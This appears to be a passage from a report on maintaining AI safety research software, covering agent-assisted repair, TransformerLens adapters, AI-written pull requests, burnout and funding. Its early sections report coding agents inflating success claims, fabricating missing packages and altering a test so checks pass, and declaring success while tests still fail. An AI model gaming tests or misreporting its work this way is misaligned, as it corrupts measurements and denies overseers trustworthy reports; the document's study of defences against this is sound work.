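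*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, because it checks how the agent obtained its number. It tested four agents on reproducing one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent for each group of papers succeeded on 41% of those with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest current agents would probably do better.

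Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents did not stop because they ran out. Some agents measured the wrong file. For seven papers, the released settings differed from those in the paper, a problem that authors can fix in a few minutes. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but the audit confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes but had 10, and another claimed 19 but had 27.

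Agents can also look for problems without running the code. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,149 papers with their repositories and compared the agents' warnings with 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub. For papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, Codex with GPT-5.5 found at least one problem related to a user's report in about 90% of cases, at $1.26 per paper. It identified the exact problem in only 25% of the individual reports.

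This is a cheap check to run before publishing code or adopting someone else's. It works best at finding missing files, broken instructions and settings that don't match the paper. Li and colleagues found it much weaker at detecting code that runs normally but produces the wrong number.

### Invented dependencies

Sometimes an honest repair is impossible because a package no longer exists or is on a server that the agent can't reach. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small repositories with this problem and gave them to two systems that set up software automatically. The agents usually wrote a fake package with the missing name. The tests then passed, and the systems mostly reported success.

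Telling the agents not to do this helped only a little. In one system, agents invented the package in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with a rule in the prompt. Some agents quoted the rule and then described the fake package as part of the normal setup. In another repository, an agent invented a secret key and changed a test to match it.

The most effective remedy combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop. Matter wrote a simpler agent whose instructions prohibited replacements and told it to report any package it couldn't obtain, using a tool that immediately ended the run. With these changes, neither of the two models tested invented anything in 16 runs each, and both still set up a normal repository every time. A reporting tool without the rule had no effect. The samples are small, but these instructions are easy to add.

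When a package is missing, an AI coding agent can invent a replacement. This is a real risk for safety tools, which often rely on packages from one person's GitHub account. An invented plotting package may only lose the user a chart, but if the missing package grades a model's replies, every score after the repair is made up.

### Repairs that change the measurements

A repaired tool can use all its real dependencies and still measure something different from the original. In RepoRescue, one fault that agents introduced was a handler that catches every error and lets the program continue. In an evaluation harness, such a handler could record a crash as a wrong answer, lowering the model's score. A repair to an interpretability library could make it return activations from before a processing step instead of after it. TransformerLens 3.0 deliberately made and announced a change of this kind,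 but an agent could make one without anyone noticing.

Stored reference outputs are the best protection, as they are when porting code. When an agent does the repair, it also matters which of those outputs the agent can see.

1. **Save outputs from the old version before the repair.** For an interpretability library, record the activations at several layers for about 20 fixed prompts, and the result of one full analysis. For an evaluation harness, record the exact prompts it sends and its grade for each of several hundred saved replies.

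2. **Run the old version twice.** The difference between the runs shows how much variation is normal, and anything clearly larger needs an explanation.

3. **Hide half of the references.** An agent that can read every expected value can adjust the code until it produces them, much as the notebook system did. Use the hidden half only for the final check.

4. **Compare individual results.** Suppose a repair changes 40 of 1,000 grades from refusal to compliance and another 40 the other way. The overall score is identical, but 8% of the grades have changed.

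5. **Plant a fault.** Change a scoring rule or skip a processing step, and see whether the comparison notices. A repository's own checks rarely do, as Shulepov found.

6. **Read every changed line.** Look for new files named after packages, altered default settings, and code that hides errors.

If nobody can run the old version, the maintainer can grade 50 replies by hand or reproduce one published number. The release notes should then warn users not to compare new scores with old ones.

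### TransformerLens's model adapters

TransformerLens is a good place to use agents because it has a ready-made set of reference outputs. TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face's own models, so its developers can compare the outputs of the two directly. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires each adapter to define the map of names, the model's settings and any rearrangement of the weights.

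When Larson announced version 3.0 in April 2026, he was working on a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter from a Hugging Face architecture's identifier. A contributor would start from the draft, and Larson hoped the whole job might eventually become automatic. Every new adapter must also go through tests that compare its outputs with Hugging Face's.

Claude has since helped to write many adapters. A copy of the project's commit log on GitCode lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author of one set of changes that includes more than 25 adapters. It isn't clear whether Larson's drafting tool produced those adapters.

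The comparisons revealed some serious errors. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the way the bridge handled word positions changed the logits, the raw scores from which a model chooses its next word, by up to 13.6. Another fault left dropout switched on in some models. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards can make the same prompt give different results each time. A researcher using the library could easily have missed either fault.

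The log on GitCode also contains a good example of a planted fault. A test for the FalconMamba model deliberately removes one normalization step and confirms that the error rises from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, which shows that the comparison would detect the missing step.

Contributors tested several adapters only on tiny models with random weights, which can confirm much of the arithmetic but may miss faults that appear in full-size models. The approach is also harder to apply where there is no reference program to compare against. For example, if an evaluation harness needs a new rule for recognizing refusals, a person has to decide what the right answers are.

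### The work that agents create

Agents also make it easy for strangers to send maintainers code that nobody has checked. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop" or something similar. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories by the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May and then stayed about level.

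About a quarter of the 1,786 pull requests, 454, were in Hugging Face's Transformers library, on which TransformerLens and many other safety tools depend. They came from 298 accounts, so blocking a few people would not have helped much. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. Only 14% of the contributors had said at the start that they used AI.

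The true number is probably much higher, because most projects close unwanted pull requests without labeling them. But some of the increase may only mean that "slop" has become a popular word, and a few of the requests may be poor work by people rather than AI. Raskin and colleagues relied on the maintainers' judgment, and in 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason.

Using AI to review code doesn't necessarily reduce maintainers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After they started, the Copilot users reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly.

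The study did not measure how long reviews took, so each review may have taken less time. Maintainers also chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work. Most of the automated accounts that Xu and colleagues studied were simple programs that update dependencies. The results therefore show little about how well Copilot reviews code written by AI agents.

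Projects can instead require contributors to do more of the checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 developers and found that most did not object to AI-written code as such. They wanted a small change with a clear reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. Inspect Evals goes further by accepting pull requests only from people it has already approved. This protects its maintainers but also shuts out newcomers who might have become maintainers.

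Maintainers of a small safety library can reasonably ask contributors to open an issue first, and then to submit a pull request that includes the output of a real run. A contributor who has used the tool can supply that output in minutes.

### What agents can take over

Agents can do most of a maintenance task when there is already a reliable way to check the result. People have to do more when checking the result requires judgment.

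| Task | What an agent can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to new versions of Python or packages | Most of the code changes | Protects the tests and compares reference outputs |
| Adding a model to an interpretability library | Drafts the adapter and runs the comparison | Decides whether a difference matters |
| Finding gaps in instructions and released files | Nearly all of the search | Confirms the problems and chooses which to fix |
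| Rerunning a published result | Runs the authors' code | Checks that the method is unchanged |
| Reviewing contributions | Comments on likely faults | Decides what to accept |
| Setting scoring rules for an evaluation | Suggests rules and finds disputed cases | Defines what the score should mean |
| Publishing releases and answering for them | Prepares the files and notes | Controls access and takes responsibility |

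An agent can save a maintainer many days of adaptive work, especially in a project with good tests. It saves less time in a repository without tests, because writing and checking them becomes the main job. Agents also can't be left to judge when they have finished. In RepoRescue, many failed sessions ended with a confident report although tests were still failing.

Someone also has to get the repair to users, which the owners of Lucent's forks never managed. Lin and colleagues counted 2,851 forks of the 47 unmaintained Python libraries, all created after maintenance had stopped, and none had replaced the original. Agents make such forks easier to produce, so there will probably be more of them.

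## Staffing and paying for maintenance

Even with coding agents, maintenance takes people's time, and lack of time was the only reason HELM's developers gave for ending active development.

### What fills a maintainer's week

hugovk, in *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, lists a year's work on Python and related projects, which a German government agency paid for in 2025. The right-hand column here shows what would make each job grow in a typical safety library.

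| Job | hugovk's total for 2025 | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Merging changes | 1,401 pull requests | More contributors |
| Dealing with reported problems | 446 issues closed | More users |
| Writing changes | 901 pull requests opened | New models and new versions of dependencies |
| Publishing releases | 55 | Anything that needs a fix quickly |
| Running project meetings | 9 chaired | More contributors |
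| Reporting spam and abuse | 67 accounts | Popularity |

These totals cover 409 repositories, so one library would need far less work. Some support also happens outside the repository. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the research platform Galaxy, counts answers on the user forum as part of maintenance, though they don't appear in the commit history.

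Some evidence about the mix of tasks comes from unitaryHACK, a yearly event where quantum software projects offer rewards for completed tasks. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) sorted 417 of these tasks from 110 repositories. New features and methods made up 54%, and documentation, examples and similar work made up 18%. The projects chose tasks that outside contributors could do, so the list probably leaves out urgent repairs and underestimates the share of routine upkeep.

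A safety library's workload depends on both its users and the models it supports, and these can grow separately. A rough formula for the hours needed in a year is:

H = F + aU + bM

A maintainer can estimate a year's work by adding the fixed hours for releases, tests and dependency updates to the hours spent helping active users and supporting new model architectures. For example, if the fixed work takes 400 hours, each of 240 users takes one hour and each of 12 architectures takes 20 hours, the total is 880 hours, or 110 eight-hour days. These numbers are invented, but a maintainer can replace them after logging a month's work.

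The formula is useful because growth in users and growth in models need different responses. Better documentation reduces the time per user but does little to reduce the work of supporting new models. Agents that draft model adapters reduce the time per model but not the time spent on reviews. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) reports that review time has often risen faster than the number of maintainers.

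Surveys show that few unpaid maintainers could supply many of these hours. *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source* (Grams, 2023) gives figures from a late 2022 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers.

| How maintainers described themselves | Over 10 hours a week | Over 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, earning most or all of their income this way | 93% | 81% |
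| Semi-professional | 51% | 27% |
| Unpaid, but would like pay | 23% | Not given |
| Unpaid and not interested in pay | 6% | Not given |

Grams concludes that pay lets people work more. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because someone who already spends 25 hours a week on a popular project is also more likely to find a sponsor.

### Why maintainers leave

Most research on maintainer burnout covers open-source software in general. In Tidelift's late 2022 survey, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered quitting, according to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*. In the 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, 60% had quit or considered it. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 50% of the 2024 group disliked being paid poorly or not at all, 49% disliked feeling unappreciated and 43% disliked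 the added stress. Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need money, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer such a survey.

In *Burnout in Open Source*, the psychologist Heath looked for the causes of burnout and found that many developers work a "double shift", with a full day's paid job followed by hours of unpaid maintenance. Insults and demands from users add to the strain, and conscientious maintainers feel guilty about saying no. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, the evidence came from published research, conversations with seven developers, and 57 pieces of community writing, most of them by white men. A study like this can identify causes but can't measure how common each one is.

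Heath also warns that pay can make burnout worse if the funder controls the work, because a lack of autonomy is a risk too. A grant that pays for a list of new features and leaves the maintainer to do the upkeep at night could easily have this effect.

Many people leave projects for reasons other than burnout. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) reviews earlier research and lists a new job, leaving school, loss of interest, lack of support from peers and technical frustrations. More pay for maintenance might keep someone who has taken a second job to cover the rent, but it is unlikely to keep a student who has just accepted the research post they always wanted, so even a project with money needs a successor.

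Warning signs may appear well before a maintainer leaves. *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) scored 68 contributors each month on 14 signals from their public activity, including work at unusual hours, fewer commits and flatter language. Of the ten contributors who had publicly disclosed burnout, six had a period of sustained high scores between 6 and 15 months before disclosing it.

The result is preliminary because Sanko and colleagues chose the weights for the 14 signals using labeled cases that included only ten disclosures. The method also requires three years of history, which many safety tools never reach. A supervisor or co-maintainer can notice some of the same signs without a score and should ask how the person is before drawing conclusions from a drop in commits.

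There is less evidence on research software specifically, but it points to some of the same problems. In *pymatgen* (2026), the developers of this materials science library say maintenance competes with papers and teaching, and they still worry about how much falls on a few core developers. *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025), a study of packages for the statistical language R, also found overworked maintainers. One offered to answer a potential successor's questions but expected to have no time to write code. Neither source measures how many academic maintainers burn out.

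Isolation could be a particular problem for developers of small safety tools. *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) reports that 31% of the 536 maintainers who answered a survey for the same German agency worked alone. A second maintainer is therefore worth paying for even when one person could do all the work, because the second can deal with an angry user or cover a holiday.

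### Research software engineers

Research software engineers build and maintain software for research. In 2012, the UK's Software Sustainability Institute held a workshop on why academia had no career for software developers. According to *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, this led to a UK association of research software engineers and later to the Society of Research Software Engineering. Engineers in the United States and other countries have formed associations too.

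Many universities now have a central group that lends engineers to research projects part-time. If five software libraries each need an engineer one day a week, none of them can offer a full-time job, but the group can hire one engineer for all five. The engineer has colleagues who can review the code, and the group can assign somebody else if that engineer leaves. The university has to pay engineers' salaries between projects, or the group will lose people whenever a grant ends.

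This arrangement should suit maintenance, but there is little good evidence that it keeps software maintained. The US survey cites earlier figures for American research software engineers, who had held their current positions for an average of 8.5 years, much longer than most doctoral students or fellows stay. But 57% of them depended at least partly on grants. In *Results from a US survey about Research Software Engineers*, 82% of respondents had no handover plan for their most important software, so a professional title does not solve the succession problem.

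Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that projects with government participation tended to last longer, while those with academic participation tended to have slightly shorter lives. Stable staff jobs could be part of the reason, but they did not test that. A useful test would compare similar libraries with and without staff time from a central group and count how many still worked three years later.

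Career prospects for people who write research software remain poor in many institutions. In the US survey, only 21% of researchers saw opportunities for advancement for people whose main job was software, compared with 42% of the 57 developers who answered. The most common job title for people who wrote software was postdoc. An engineer in a temporary research post has to leave when the contract ends, however good the software is.

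A safety researcher at a university with a central software engineering group should ask, before the first release, for half a day a week of an engineer's time. The engineer can then set up the tests and learn the code while its author is still there. Independent fellows usually have no such group, which is one reason so many small safety tools depend on donations.

### Where the money comes from

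The simplest source of maintenance funding is a line in an ordinary research grant. Of the 710 people who answered the US survey's question about this, 29% had requested money to maintain software and 48% to develop it. Respondents tended to rate their maintenance funding as insufficient. The survey went mainly to people who already had grants from two large US science agencies, so it doesn't describe fellows or students. It didn't cover why the others left maintenance out of their budgets, but a likely reason, given in *pymatgen*, is that grant agencies strongly prefer new research.

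A few funders pay for maintenance directly. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative did so through its Essential Open Source Software for Science program, but the program focused on biomedical tools, so it would have been hard to get funding for an interpretability library. Schmidt Sciences has paid for engineering teams at universities through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, which is most useful to researchers who can work with those teams.

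The table lists other schemes with their published scale and what is known of their status in 2026.

| Scheme | Scale | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Fund, Germany | €50,000 to about €1 million per project | Rolling applications, according to a May listing |
| Sovereign Tech Fellowship, Germany | 14 people in 2026, up from six | Current fellows already chosen |
| EU Sovereign Tech Fund | Proposal for at least €350 million over seven years | Pilot stage |
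| Long-Term Future Fund | $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 | Closing; the Transformative AI Fund replaces it |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | $1.38 million for 138 projects by March 2026 | Active in March |

The Sovereign Tech Fund has the clearest rules. According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* page, it accepts widely used base technologies, such as programming libraries and encryption tools, but not prototypes. Applicants must show that the technology matters to sectors such as health care or energy, and that other funders aren't already paying enough for the work. Getting from application to contract normally takes about six months, and the agency warned in 2025 that budget delays could add several more. Interoperable Europe puts the fund's total at more than €24.6 million for over 60 projects, with payments tied to milestones.

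Most safety libraries are probably not used widely enough to qualify for the Sovereign Tech Fund. It would be better to support an application from a package that many safety tools depend on, because fixes to that package would help all of them. Kindora's listing for the fund gives no deadline, but applicants should confirm that with the agency that runs it.

A larger European proposal would pay for maintenance and security and map which components other software relies on, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). In 2026, hugovk wrote that a pilot was about to start, so a safety library can't count on that money yet.

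AI safety grantmakers are a more natural source of funding. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out an average of about $37,000 per grant over 16 months and accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screening. EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a fund that has full-time staff and a focus on AI. The new fund plans to give early-stage support quickly and to tolerate failure, which suits building a new tool better than maintaining an old one. Applicants can still point out that a maintained library makes other people's early-stage research cheaper.

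The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, also makes most of its grants to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. An application to such a fund should name the safety studies that use the library and explain what would happen to them without it, which would be much more persuasive than a download count.

Sponsorship rarely pays a salary. The GitHub fund averages $10,000 per project, based on figures in Worldcube's *Is Open Source Still Worth It in 2026?* (2026). In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 3% of maintainers had received income from open-source foundations and 1% from governments. Sixty percent were unpaid, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Small donations can still pay for web hosting or the computers that run automated tests.

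Some fellowships support people in research software without paying for maintenance. The UK's Software Sustainability Institute selected 25 fellows from 85 applicants for 2026, and its *Introducing 2026 fellowship cohort insights and celebrations* describes them as ambassadors for good practice. The role can help a maintainer meet future contributors, but it doesn't pay for two days a week of the maintainer's time.

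### What safety libraries have received

The known grants to safety libraries are small, and several were for a single task. The $13,000 for TransformerLens was to build its new bridge. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, asked for computing time to make feature dashboards. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* page calls this "a targeted grant for a specific task". Neel Nanda had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of the request.

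Inspect Evals came closer to getting money for ordinary upkeep. One funder's record on Manifund lists a $19,703 donation to the project and another donation to SAELens and other Decode projects.

This kind of funding is fast, and the people giving it understand the tools. But a few individuals make many of the decisions, so if one of them loses interest in interpretability, several libraries could lose support in the same year. A maintainer with one donor should look for a second before the grant runs out.

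The list is also incomplete because companies and institutes pay some maintainers a salary, which doesn't appear on a donation site. AISI's contracts for Inspect Evals and the engineering time NVIDIA gives garak may be worth far more than all of these donations.

### Getting credit for software

Funders and universities can't easily reward work that their records leave out. Carlin and Rainer (2025), in *Tracking research software outputs in the UK*, examined the public database where UK research grant recipients report what they produced. In February 2025, only 0.85% of its entries (8,988 of 1,056,247) were software.

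That percentage doesn't show how much software is missing, since many grants produce none and one piece of software can support dozens of papers. The links are stronger evidence of a problem. About 26% of the software entries had no web address, and only 55% had one that worked when Carlin and Rainer checked it automatically. Some of the other sites may have blocked the check. If every site that refused access or kept redirecting was working, the share would rise to 62%.

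The records have improved very slowly. Between July 2023 and February 2025, the number of software entries grew by 24%, but the share with a working link rose by less than one percentage point. Twelve universities supplied more than half of the entries, so maintainers elsewhere may be doing equally useful work that nobody has reported.

Even a perfect list would give more credit for new software than for upkeep. Maintaining a library may bring citations eventually, but Carlin and Rainer argue that it earns far less credit per hour than writing another paper. In an earlier survey that the US study cites, 47% of research software engineers became co-authors when their software contributed to a paper, 18% received only an acknowledgment and 21% received no mention.

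Laboratories can fix part of this without waiting for a new promotion system. They can report each library to the funder with a permanent link, cite the exact release used in a paper, and list current maintainers as authors of that release. The R study found that maintainers sometimes negotiate authorship when a new person takes over. A written agreement before the handover is better, because without one a successor could spend two years improving a tool while every citation goes to its founder.

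### A yearly budget for one library

The library that needs 880 hours a year can be maintained by a lead maintainer working a day and a half each week and a second maintainer working one day. Swillus found that about a third of the maintainers surveyed could imagine working part-time on a fellowship, for example one day a week, so people willing to work these hours should exist.

Two public funding requests give a range for maintainers' pay. Bryce Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of work on TransformerLens, or $60,000 a year. Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 for three months of work on Inspect Evals. If that money was meant to cover the increase it wanted from 1.2 to three full-time-equivalent staff, the rate was about $111,000 per person per year. Both figures come from people who maintain this kind of software, though neither is a standard salary.

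The project also needs a way to receive the money. A fiscal host holds funds for projects without their own legal entity. Littauer and colleagues say hosts may charge a tenth of what universities do, though getting accepted can be slow. This budget assumes charges of 5% for a fiscal host and 50% for a university, plus $5,000 for computing and access to commercial models.

| Yearly cost | Lower pay, fiscal host | Higher pay, fiscal host | Higher pay, university |
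|---|---|---|---|
| Lead maintainer, 1.5 days a week | $18,000 | $33,300 | $33,300 |
| Second maintainer, 1 day a week | $12,000 | $22,200 | $22,200 |
| Computing and model access | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Host's charge | $1,750 | $3,025 | $30,250 |
| Total | $36,750 | $63,525 | $90,750 |

The middle column is the safest for planning. Over half of the maintainers in the German survey had more than ten years' professional experience, and people with that much experience can earn much more than $60,000 elsewhere. Independent contractors would also have to pay for their own insurance and time off out of the lower figure.

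The lowest total is almost the same as an average Long-Term Future Fund grant. It is too small for the Sovereign Tech Fund, whose minimum is €50,000, and nearly four times what GitHub's fund has paid per project. Five laboratories that rely on the library could cover the middle budget by each adding about $12,700 a year to a research grant. That may be easier than finding one funder for the whole amount, and the library would survive for a while if any one laboratory stopped paying.

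### Whether the money should go to new research

The same $63,525 would pay a researcher at the higher rate for almost seven months. A funder could reasonably prefer a new experiment to another year of dependency updates, especially when safety research is short of people.

The comparison changes if researchers already lose time because nobody maintains the library. At $111,000 for 220 working days, one day costs about $505, so the budget buys 126 days. If maintenance saves each user three days a year, as before, it breaks even at 42 users. Above that number, the funder gets more new research by paying for maintenance.

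AI agents weaken this argument for paying a maintainer. If a user with an agent can repair a private copy in one day instead of three, the library needs 126 users to break even. But users who each repair their own copy can end up with slightly different versions of the same measurement, so much of a paid maintainer's value now comes from checking one version properly and publishing it for everyone.

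Days saved for current users are a better measure of the value of maintenance than the cost of rewriting the software. AstroPy's developers estimated that replacing their astronomy library would cost about $8.5 million. The estimate helped show how much work had gone into the library, but old code isn't worth keeping just because it was expensive to write, and agents have made rewriting cheaper.

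Paying maintainers is useful here mainly because it frees their time. Some would certainly carry on for free, as a funder might suspect. Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* reports that maintainers in two surveys ranked enjoyment, learning and making an impact above pay. But the lead role in this budget takes 12 hours a week, and fewer than a quarter of the unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's survey who wanted pay worked more than ten.

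The objection holds for code that its owners should freeze or retire anyway, but is much weaker for a shared evaluation harness used in release decisions.

Maintenance has one disadvantage in a grant competition. The workshop report *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) notes that the effects of maintenance are spread over many people and hard to measure. An applicant can make them easier to see by recording four things from the start: how many active projects import the library, how long it takes to support a major new model, how many user reports wait more than a month, and whether the second maintainer has published a release alone. The funder can pay for a year, review those records in the ninth month, and tell the maintainers then whether the money will continue. That leaves them three months to find another source or hand the library over.
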